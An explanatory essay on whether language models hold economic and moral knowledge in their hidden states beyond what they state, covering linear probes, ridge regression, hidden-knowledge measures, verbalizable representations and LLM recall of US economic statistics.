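# Whether Language Models Hold Economic and Moral Knowledge They Do Not State

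## Hidden states, probes and text answers

A large language model writes text by repeatedly computing which word is likely to come next and adding one. To get from the input text to the next word, it calculates long lists of numbers. A researcher with access to these lists can fit a small statistical model that uses them to predict a fact, and sometimes its estimate is better than the language model's written answer. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025), a Bank of England study, found this for many statistics about regions and firms. Researchers disagree about how much such a result shows. It is also unclear what would count as a similar result for morality, which has no official statistics to check answers against.

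### From prompt to answer

One example is the prompt "The unemployment rate in Orange County, California in 2019 was", given to Llama 3 8B-Instruct. The prompt follows the template of the Bank of England study. It names a statistic, a place and a year, and stops where the number should come. The study mostly relied on this model, which Meta released in April 2024. It is a small model, with about eight billion adjustable numbers, or weights.

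The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. Each token has a vector, here an ordered list of 4,096 numbers, in a table that the model learned in training. At this stage "Orange" has the same vector whether the text is about a county or a fruit.

The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as adding to a running total at every token's position. One part of the layer, called attention, collects information from the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The other part, a feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly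 simplified, layer ℓ computes

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The total h(ℓ) is the token's **hidden state** at layer ℓ. Attention in these models covers only the current token and earlier ones, so the hidden state of "Orange" contains nothing about 2019, while that of the last token, "was", can draw on the whole prompt. Researchers therefore often use the last token's hidden state. *Structured but Silent* (2026), for example, extracts it in a single pass, before the model produces any of its answer. For the Orange County prompt, this gives 32 vectors, one per layer, each with 4,096 numbers.

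Only the last of the 32 leads directly to a word. The model rescales it and multiplies it by a large matrix, which yields one score for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token k = exp(score k) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Suppose the probabilities are 0.45 for "3", 0.40 for "4", and 0.15 spread over thousands of other tokens. The program then either picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the prompt and runs the whole computation again to get the next one. After a few rounds, the appended tokens form the text output, for example "3.1 percent".

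### Where information gets lost

Some of the loss may happen inside the model, if late layers overwrite what earlier layers computed, but the evidence suggests that this loss is small. Buckmann and colleagues got their best estimates from layer 25 of 32, but most of the layers they tried came close, and only layer 5, the earliest they tried, did clearly worse. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) estimated the locations of places and the dates of people and events from hidden states. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

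The last matrix need not lose much information either. It turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into about 128,000 scores, enough in principle to recover nearly the whole vector. But the scores concern only the next token, and a reader of the text output never sees them. Under greedy decoding, a model that gives "3" a probability of 0.45 and "4" a probability of 0.40 writes the same "3" as a model that gives "3" a probability of 0.95.

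Numbers are harder still because they usually take several tokens. A "3" may be the start of 3.1 or of 31,000, and only the later tokens show which. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tested how much of the full number the hidden states contain before the first digit appears. They fed artificial time series to Llama-2-7B, which writes each digit as a separate token, and drew 100 continuations for each series. They then trained small neural networks on the hidden states of each series' last token to predict the mean and median of the draws and the greedy answer, the single number the model would write. The networks placed the number in the right order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. For series with values between −1 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.006 for the mean and the median and 0.015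 for the greedy answer. Similar networks recovered the spread of the draws.

This is good evidence that the hidden state contains more information about the model's range of possible answers than any single answer does. The networks learned to predict the model's own output, not the true continuation of the series, so the result is not evidence that the answers are right. The series also did not consist of economic facts.

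Some information is lost after the model has answered, when a script extracts the figure and its unit from the text. A small model may write "3.1%" for one county and a sentence with two numbers for the next. Buckmann and colleagues wrote extensive rules for this extraction, checked the results by hand, and discarded answers outside the expected range, such as an unemployment rate above 50%. Any remaining misreadings lower the measured accuracy of the text output, even though they are not the model's errors.

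### Base and instruction-tuned models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) divides the models' development into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text (15.6 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 3 model). The result is a **base model**, which contains a great deal of information about the world but does not reliably do what a user requests. For example, it may well continue a question with more questions. In post-training, developers tune the base model on example responses to instructions and on human preferences between responses. This produces an **instruction-tuned model**, the kind used in chat. Meta published both versions and put "Instruct" in the names of the instruction-tuned models.

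The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models matters when comparing hidden states with text, because post-training changes which tokens are probable, and not only by making answers more accurate. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) leaves out instruction-tuned models because the altered probabilities would have confounded its comparison. Gurnee and Tegmark also worked with base models. The Bank of England study used instruction-tuned models, and Buckmann and colleagues think it plausible that training against hallucination (the confident statement of falsehoods) had made these models less inclined or less able to make educated guesses. When the researchers phrased the prompt as a question, the response rate for US firms fell and the model occasionally refused to answer. A gap between hidden state and text could therefore reflect trained caution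 in an instruction-tuned model, but not in a base model.

### Linear probes and ridge regression

To build a **linear probe** for unemployment, a researcher runs the prompt once for each of many counties, saves the hidden state of "was" at one layer, and pairs it with the published unemployment rate. The probe's estimate for a county is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in its hidden state h:

estimate = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

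Fitting the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b, without changing the language model. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a more powerful one could derive much of the answer itself, and its success would then reveal less about the hidden state. Gurnee and Tegmark found that nonlinear probes were only minimally better than linear ones for places and dates.

Choosing the weights by simply minimising the squared errors on the counties with known rates fails badly when there are few such counties. With 25 counties and 4,096 weights, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce all 25 rates exactly, barring duplicates, as *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) notes for the general case. Other sets of weights would fit 25 random numbers just as exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the weights will predict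 the rate in another county.

Ridge regression deals with the problem by charging for large weights. It chooses w and b to minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − estimateᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

where yᵢ is the true rate in county i. The first sum is the squared error and the second is the penalty. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily the penalty counts. Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced the method in 1970 for data in which the inputs overlap so much that ordinary least squares has no unique or stable solution. *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019) gives this history.

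The effect is easiest to see with a single input that averages zero, where the solution is w = Σhy / (Σh² + λ). If the input varies a lot between counties, with Σh² = 200 and Σhy = 600, its weight is 3 without a penalty and 2.86 with λ = 10. If it hardly varies, with Σh² = 2 and Σhy = 6, its weight is also 3 without a penalty but drops to 0.5 with λ = 10. The less precisely the data determine a weight, the more the penalty shrinks it towards zero. With thousands of inputs, the same holds for combinations of them. As *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) puts it, ridge regression shrinks the poorly determined ones.

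The standard way to choose λ is K-fold cross-validation, because no formula gives the right value in advance. The researcher splits the training cases into, say, five parts. For each candidate λ, they fit the probe on four parts and record its error on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. They then pick the λ with the lowest average error. Buckmann and colleagues tried 50 values between 0.00001 and 100,000.

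When the property is a yes-or-no label, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" in moral examples, instead of a quantity, the usual probe is logistic regression. It uses the same weighted sum and the same penalty on the weights, but passes the sum through a curve that runs from 0 to 1 to give a probability.

### Testing on held-out cases

Even with a penalty, a probe with 4,096 weights can memorise a lot, so high accuracy on the training counties may only reflect memorisation. A property is **decodable** if a probe can predict it on held-out cases, which were not used to choose either the weights or λ.

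If counties from the same state appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can score respectably by extracting only the name of the state. For example, a probe trained on most of California can learn the typical rate for Californian counties and predict that rate for Orange County. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the same worry about maps. A probe that could tell only which country a place is in might put every place at the centre of its country and still seem to have found latitude and longitude. They therefore trained probes with one whole country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so guessing scores 0.5. For the largest Llama-2 model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from training. The probe had relied on country membership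 to some extent, but it still did much better than chance without it. The Bank of England study takes the same precaution in its main test, where no US state contributes counties to both the training and test sets.

Even with a careful split, probe results have limits. The probe is trained on true unemployment rates for other counties, which the model does not see when it writes its answer, so part of the probe's advantage may come from fitting the usual scale and spread of the figures. Gurnee and Tegmark say of their own method that a probe's success does not imply that the model uses the decoded information. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran similar probes on fixed word vectors, computed only from which words occur together, and could decode much of the same information. The language models still did clearly better on several tests, but Barenholtz concludes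 that decodability alone cannot distinguish a representation of a property from information already present in such word associations.

The Bank of England study scores the estimates mainly by **Spearman correlation**, which compares only the order of the cases. The example below uses five invented counties.

| County | True rate (%) | Estimate (%) | True rank | Estimated rank | Difference squared |
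|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 18.0 | 5.2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With n cases and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)). Here that is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A perfect ordering gives 1, a fully reversed one gives −1, and one unrelated to the truth gives a value around 0. The estimate for County E is wrong by almost 13 percentage points, but this doesn't lower the score because E still comes last. Buckmann and colleagues chose the measure because it limits the effect of a few wild values from garbled text answers. However, estimates can have a Spearman correlation of 0.9 and still be too inaccurate for economists to use as they stand. R², the other common score, measures the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates account for,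 so it also depends on the actual size of the estimates.

### Two senses of economic knowledge, and two of moral knowledge

In the Bank of England study, economic knowledge means facts about places and firms, such as a county's unemployment rate or a company's total assets. Anyone can check a model's estimates of these against published figures. But economic knowledge can also mean a grasp of concepts that enter into decisions, such as risk aversion. A risk-averse person takes 50 dollars for certain over an even chance of 110 dollars, although the gamble is worth 55 on average. A model might define risk aversion flawlessly and still ignore risk when choosing between gambles. Testing whether it has the concept in the relevant sense, which its recall of county statistics doesn't indicate, therefore requires looking at its choices and at whether something inside the model that corresponds to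 risk aversion changes them.

The term "moral knowledge" is even more ambiguous. It can mean knowing what people judge to be right or wrong, for instance that most respondents in a survey condemn breaking a promise for a small gain, or it can mean knowing what is right. Training a probe requires a value of y for every case, and in morality people supply that value, whether as paid annotators, survey respondents or writers of a set of examples. If the probe does well on held-out cases, the hidden states predict those people's judgments.

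If the annotators came from a society that accepted slavery, a probe could match their labels perfectly and still be wrong on one of the plainest moral questions. Recruiting more or wiser annotators would change whose judgments the probe predicts, but it would still predict judgments. Methods that extract moral verdicts without human labels have the same problem, because researchers still need human labels to evaluate the verdicts. A better survey can correct errors in unemployment figures, but no survey can settle whether a majority is right about slavery. Someone who thinks considered human judgments usually track moral truth may take a successful probe as indirect evidence that the model knows moral truths. That inference rests on a philosophical argument linking judgment to truth, since the experiments can test only whether the model knows what people judge.

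## What would count as knowing more than is said

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can recognise a friend's face among thousands of strangers but usually can't say how they do it. Their success is evidence that they know something. When a language model writes the wrong unemployment rate, there is no such evidence. The only sign that it knows better may be the estimates of a probe that a researcher trained, and whether those count as the model's knowledge depends on what "knowledge" means.

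### Tacit knowledge as a cause of behaviour

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a definition of what it is for a neural network to know a rule, and Budding (2025) applies it to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. The definition requires more than behaviour that fits the rule, but it doesn't require the system to contain the rule in explicit form, such as a database entry for the capital of France that a program looks up.

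Behaviour that fits a rule is weak evidence that a system knows the rule, because the same behaviour can fit several rules. If a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly, its behaviour may fit both the rule "pointy ears mean cat" and the rule "slit pupils mean cat". W. V. Quine raised this problem in 1970 against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar. Several sets of rules can describe the same speech, so he asked how anyone could tell which set guides the speaker.

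According to Davies, a system has **tacit knowledge** of a rule if a structure inside it causes the behaviour that the rule describes, even though the rule isn't written down anywhere. Budding explains Davies's three conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

*Semantic description* requires that the inputs and outputs stand for something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower clearly do.

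*Causal systematicity* requires that cases with a common meaning also have a common cause. Every sentence about the Eiffel Tower must lead to "Paris" through the same internal mechanism, and every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate must lead to "Berlin" through another. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail this condition even if all its answers were right. Experiments can distinguish the two networks, because altering a shared mechanism changes all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, whereas altering one memorised link changes only one. Davies can also use this difference to reply to Quine.

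*Syntactic structure* requires that inputs that share a meaning also share a physical property that triggers their common mechanism. "Syntactic" here refers to physical form, not grammar. For example, one pattern of activity might appear whenever the input is about the Eiffel Tower.

Davies thought neural networks fail the condition of syntactic structure. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context, so the pattern for "coffee" is slightly different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If no single pattern is common to all inputs about coffee, different inputs may activate different mechanisms, in which case the network isn't causally systematic either.

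Budding replies that the condition is stricter than its purpose requires. Language models give words with similar meanings similar vectors, so later layers can process them in the same way even if the patterns are not identical. Meeting this weaker condition makes a common mechanism possible but does not show that one exists. For single words, a model such as Llama 3 comes closer to meeting Davies's original condition than Budding's reply suggests, because "coffee" starts with the same vector in every text. Paraphrases with no words in common are harder cases.

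Budding's argument therefore depends mostly on experiments that edit a model. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) disrupted a model's internal activity while it completed a factual sentence, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought back the right answer. Feed-forward computations in the middle layers mattered most. They then changed one of these computations so that, for instance, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged, as we would expect if one mechanism handles all the sentences about a fact.

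Budding rightly calls this evidence preliminary. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that editing other parts of the model worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model had stored the fact in the part that was edited. Some edits also failed to carry over or affected unrelated facts.

Even with better evidence, tacit knowledge in Davies's sense would differ from what the Bank of England study seems to have found, because it can be stated and it can be false. The imaginary network writes "Paris" whenever a sentence requires it. After the edit, the model has a mechanism that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and this mechanism could meet the three conditions as well as the old one did. Budding leaves open whether "knowledge" is the right word for such structures. To find out whether a model has more correct information than it states, researchers need to compare its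 internal states with its outputs and check both against the facts.

### A measure of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, provide such a measure. They start from a list of possible answers to a question, some correct and some incorrect, and a method that gives each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

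The example below uses invented scores for the question "What is the capital of Australia?". Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Model's own check | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | yes | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| The city of Canberra | yes | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Sydney | no | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Melbourne | no | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
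| Perth | no | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **K** | | **3/6** | **5/6** | **5/6** |

The model is more likely to write "Canberra" than "Melbourne" or "Perth", but not than "Sydney". It is more likely to write "The city of Canberra" than "Perth", but not than "Melbourne" or "Sydney". Ranking the answers by probability therefore gets three of the six pairs right. The probe gets five right, and its only mistake is ranking "The city of Canberra" below "Sydney".

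A model has **hidden knowledge** of a set of facts if some internal score, such as a probe's, gives a clearly higher average K than every external score (one based on the model's output probabilities). In the example, the probe beats the probability of writing the answer but only ties with the model's own check (reading a proposed answer and judging whether it is correct), so the example contains no hidden knowledge. If the check had ranked only four pairs correctly, the probe's K would have been 25% higher than the best external K.

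A finding of hidden knowledge is always provisional, because nobody can try every external score and someone may later find one that makes better use of the outputs.

### The experiment

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open instruction-tuned models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The first is also the main model in the Bank of England study. They used about 1,700 questions on who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. These answers are hard to guess because there are so many possibilities. Someone's spouse could be any of billions of people, whereas there are only about 200 capital cities.

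For each question, the model generated its greedy answer and another 1,000 answers sampled at random according to its probabilities. A larger model from a different family then compared every answer with the recorded one. The researchers checked 1,080 of these verdicts by hand and estimated that more than 99% were accurate. The recorded answer was missing from the samples for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it.

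The three external scores were the probability that the model would write the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability it gave to "correct" as against "incorrect" when checking the answer. The last score allows a finer ranking than the verdict the model would write.

The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden states for a question and a proposed answer. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 separate questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They chose questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding and obtained the wrong answers by sampling more randomly. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to recognise questions the model can answer instead of recognising correct answers.

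The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores for every model and every kind of question. It beat the best of them by 40% on average, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the model's own check, which did especially well for Llama. Comparing the probe only with the probability of writing each answer would have made Llama's hidden knowledge look considerably larger.

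One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never wrote the recorded answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The probability of writing the answer ranked three pairs correctly, the length-adjusted probability two, the model's check five, and the probe all eight.

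The probe ranked the answers perfectly, but it gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 of being correct and put "Volvo" just ahead of "BMW Group", at 0.080 against 0.065. K depends only on the order, so a model can have perfect knowledge of a fact on this measure even when the probe rates every answer as more likely wrong than right.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the recorded answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never written it. For 7.2% of the questions, no other correct wording appeared either and the model gave the recorded answer a probability below 1%, so sampling more answers would hardly have helped.

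The practical gain was modest. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the most probable sampled answer gave 22.3%, so the probe's advantage over this simpler method was 1.4 percentage points. The published comparison doesn't include choosing by the model's own check of its answers, which was the best external score. The samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe often missed one that was available. When the researchers added the recorded answers to the sampled answers, the probe's choices were correct 32.0% of the time.

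The study also used only one wording of each question, although the definition calls for an average over paraphrases, and the cost of sampling and judging so many answers limited it to models with seven to nine billion weights.

### How much the outputs already contain

Some claims about hidden knowledge compare a probe only with the model's written answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that this comparison can be misleading. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

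A linear probe did far better, reaching an AUC of 0.96 on types of argument missing from its training data (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one). But the model's output scores also contained most of this information. The difference between its scores for YES and NO reached an AUC of 0.89 without any training. This difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive for invalid ones too, so the model always wrote YES. Moving the threshold for YES by a fixed amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%. In an eight-billion-weight model of the same family, the probe's advantage was smaller, with an AUC of 0.989 against 0.980 for the output scores.

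This is a serious objection to comparing a probe with written answers alone, but it does not explain the results of *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues already used the probability behind the model's check, and a misplaced threshold doesn't affect how that probability ranks the answers. The tasks also differ, because a model can work out whether a conclusion follows from premises in the prompt but has to recall who wrote an obscure book. Villuri and colleagues do show that, on at least one task, almost nothing remains hidden once researchers use the outputs well.

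Results on multiple-choice questions are similarly mixed. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to predict the right option from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the probes were about 20 percentage points more accurate than the models' own choices. On four of the five tests of knowledge, the difference was less than one point. When a model only has to recognise the right answer among a few options, probes may find little factual knowledge that its choices don't already show.

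The gaps were larger where a model tended to make a particular kind of mistake. In BBQ, a test of social bias, about half the questions can't be answered from the text, so the correct choice is "undetermined". Llama chose this option in only 13–27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38–51%. Part of this difference may come from the training labels, which would teach a probe that "undetermined" is often correct. Park and colleagues also compared their probes with the option each model chose, not with the best score obtainable from its output probabilities.

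*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also supports the decision of Gekhman and colleagues to compare answers within each question. It examines whether hidden states early in a model's reasoning predict that its final answer will be correct. Across different questions, the hidden states add little to easily computed signals such as the model's confidence and the difficulty of the question. But they can still separate a correct from an incorrect answer to the same question, where difficulty is no help.

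### What a model can put into words

A probe's success does not explain why the model fails to state the information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Wes Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic, examines which internal representations a model can report. It mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for directions in the hidden state that make particular words more likely. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the final hidden state changes when a number at an earlier layer changes slightly. For layer ℓ, the researchers computed

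J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

over a thousand prompts, including the effects on later tokens. Multiplying this by the matrix that produces the model's word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the hidden state in the direction for "soccer" tends to make the model write "soccer", now or later. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the model is generally able to say, not just what it is about to say in one text.

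In one experiment, the researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the model answered. When they swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction, the model named rugby.

They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part made up of these word directions and a remainder. The researchers swapped each part separately for that of another concept, scaling both changes to the same size. The word directions accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation, but swapping them brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

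The method partly guarantees this result, since it looks for directions that affect words. More surprisingly, the same small part also mattered in reasoning the model did not write out. For example, to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model must first identify the animal as a spider. Across 90 such two-step questions, swapping the verbalizable part of the intermediate concept changed the answer to match on 61% of trials, compared with 28% when the remainder was swapped.

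A model can also use information without drawing on its verbalizable form. The researchers had Claude continue passages with lines of a regular width. It broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line in one passage, numbers did appear. Claude answered 46, and after the same swap it answered 65.

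An experiment on the language of a passage gave a similar result. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes how researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model processing a Spanish passage. The model then called the language French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

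In these experiments, the line length was missing from the lens during one task but became available when the question required it, so a failed prompt is weak evidence that no prompt would work. The experiments also suggest that a probe might succeed where the model's answers fail, because it can use the whole hidden state, including the large part that has little direct effect on what the model reports.

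It is uncertain how far this applies to economic figures. The lens has directions only for single tokens, and many figures span several tokens. Swapping number words also worked less reliably than swapping countries. The model may handle small numbers outside its verbalizable representations, or the lens may find the wrong directions for them.

### Three questions for judging the evidence

One test is whether a probe trained on the model's internal states is more accurate than the best use of the model's outputs. A single greedy answer is a weak baseline for this comparison. Fairer baselines include the model's probabilities, an average of many sampled answers, and a prompt with worked examples. The worked examples give the model some of the information that the probe gets from its training labels.

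One test is whether a probe on the model's hidden states is more accurate than a classifier trained only on the input text. *Structured but Silent* makes this comparison for probes that identify which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 94% of the time and the text classifiers 83–86%, so the wording alone was usually enough to identify the capabilities. On requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes fell to 60% and the text classifiers to 36–39%, which widened the probes' lead from 8–11 percentage points to 21–24.

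For factual questions, it would also help to compare probes with predictions from the text alone. Villuri and colleagues found that when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the answer text predict correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes. Gekhman and colleagues did not compare their probe with a classifier trained only on the text of the answers. For economic statistics, a suitable comparison is a probe on static word embeddings, the fixed word vectors that Barenholtz tested.

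*Does the model itself use the information?* Davies's condition of causal systematicity requires the model to use it, but K can be high even if nothing in the model's behaviour depends on what the probe reads. To test for use, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the model's answers or choices change. A negative result is harder to interpret. Changing the number directions had no effect on Claude's line breaks, but the model was plainly using the width of the lines, so the researchers must have left intact the representation it used to place the breaks.

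## What models state when asked for economic figures

A model's hidden states can contain unstated economic knowledge only if its outputs are inaccurate or incomplete. The quality of the economic figures it states depends heavily on which figure researchers request and how they ask for it.

### Recall of national statistics

In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past US figures on the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation, real GDP growth and industrial production growth. The model had no internet access, so it had to rely on its training. The prompt told it to reason step by step and always give a single number. They ran each query ten times and averaged the answers.

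The table shows the root mean squared error, in percentage points, for four of the decades. This measure gives the typical size of an error, with extra weight on large errors.

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

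The model recalls unemployment figures since 1990 almost perfectly. For GDP, it gets the booms and recessions roughly right but misses many of the quarter-to-quarter swings. For industrial production, it misses almost all of those swings.

Part of this contrast comes from the series. Unemployment moves slowly and each inflation figure covers a whole year, so a rough memory of the period gets close to the right number. The two growth series measure single quarters at an annual rate, and they fluctuate widely. Volatility may also explain part of the difference between decades. Less text about the 1950s may have survived into the training data, but the economy was also more volatile then, and Crane and colleagues point out that a model returning something like a moving average would make larger errors in volatile times. Errors also roughly doubled over the year before the model's training data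 ended in April 2024, perhaps because people had not yet written much about those months.

These are among the most widely reported statistics in the world. A county's mortgage delinquency rate appears in far fewer texts, so we should expect models to answer plain questions about it less accurately.

### Later information in earlier estimates

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP growth and later revise it. Crane and colleagues asked the model for each figure separately and found that its answers blended the two. Using data for 1980–2019, they modelled each answer as a weighted average of the first estimate and the revised figure. When they asked for the revised figure, the weights were 0.59 on the revised figure and 0.41 on the first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, the weights were 0.66 on the first estimate and 0.34 on the revised figure. If the first estimate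 was 2.0% and the revised figure 3.0%, these weights give an answer of about 2.6% when the model is asked for the revised figure and 2.3% when it is asked for the first estimate.

The researchers also tested whether growth in the next quarter affects the estimate for the current one. They told the model not to use any data from after the quarter in question, and then computed

error(t) = published growth(t) − model's estimate(t)

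surprise(t+1) = published growth(t+1) − growth that forecasters expected at time t

The expectations came from the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. If the model had followed the instruction, its errors should have been unrelated to the surprises, which nobody could have foreseen. A simple regression found no relationship. But once the researchers controlled for current and past growth and for the forecast itself, a surprise one point higher was associated with an estimate 0.27 points higher in 1960–1989 and 0.16 points higher in 1990–2024, excluding 2020. The effect was not significant over the whole period including 2020.

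Crane and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because it depends on the assumption that the professional forecasts made nearly full use of the information available at the time. The evidence that models blend first and revised figures is stronger because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

The model is similarly imprecise about release dates. For each day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, the researchers asked it which month's figures were the latest available for each of 13 monthly indicators. For most indicators, it named a month whose figures had not yet been released on fewer than 7% of days. But these errors fell on different days for different indicators, so on 20.2% of days the model made this error for at least one indicator. It named an out-of-date month even more often. Telling the model to stop being cautious made its answers more accurate for construction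 spending but less accurate for consumer prices.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to imitate a forecaster from the past. It matters less for ranking counties in a single year, because a county with high unemployment in 2018 usually had high unemployment in 2019 too.

### Adding geographic context

A plain question may also fail because it doesn't identify its subject in terms the model can use. *GeoLLM* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from midtown Manhattan. Given only the latitude and longitude, GPT-3.5 put the population density at 5.2 on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. When the researchers added the address and a list of ten nearby places with distances and directions, such as "0.7 km North: Columbus Circle", the model answered 9.0, which was correct. The added details came from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and included no population figures.

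GPT-3.5 scored up to 3.3 times as high when given information about nearby places as when given coordinates alone. The score was r², the square of the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the true values. It equals 1 when the estimates, plotted against the true values, fall exactly on a straight line.

The names in the prompt could have been enough to predict much of the answer, so Manvi and colleagues also trained conventional methods on the information in the prompt and on the values of neighbouring places. For US home values, with 100 known values to learn from, GPT-3.5 reached an r² of 0.74, compared with 0.40 for the best of these methods. For mean income, GPT-3.5 reached 0.46 and the best conventional method 0.10. GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, scored 0.00 on both. GPT-3.5's advantage seems to come from what it learned in its original training.

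However, these results come from fine-tuning, not prompting alone. Manvi and colleagues adjusted the models' weights using between 100 and 10,000 places with known values. Like a probe, a fine-tuned model learns from correct answers, but it produces its estimate as text. *GeoLLM* is good evidence that regional information can reach the text output after some training, but weaker evidence that an unmodified model would state it.

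*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) reports ratings from models that were given no examples to learn from. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with true population density and 0.83 with infant mortality, so the model's written answers can put places in roughly the right order.

### Asking for related features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What can LLM tell us about cities?*, used a less direct method. They first asked a model which features of a city are relevant to the figure they wanted. For nitrogen dioxide pollution, these included traffic, industrial activity and population density. They then had the model score every city on each feature from 0 to 10. Finally, they trained a standard predictor on the scores, using cities whose true figures they knew.

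Taxi traffic in New York shows why this might work. Hourly taxi trip counts for each zone are unlikely to be in a model's training data, because they have to be computed from raw trip records. But the model can state that the Garment District is mainly commercial and Arden Heights mainly residential. Commercial zones have many drop-offs in the morning and many pick-ups in the evening, and a predictor can learn this pattern from other zones.

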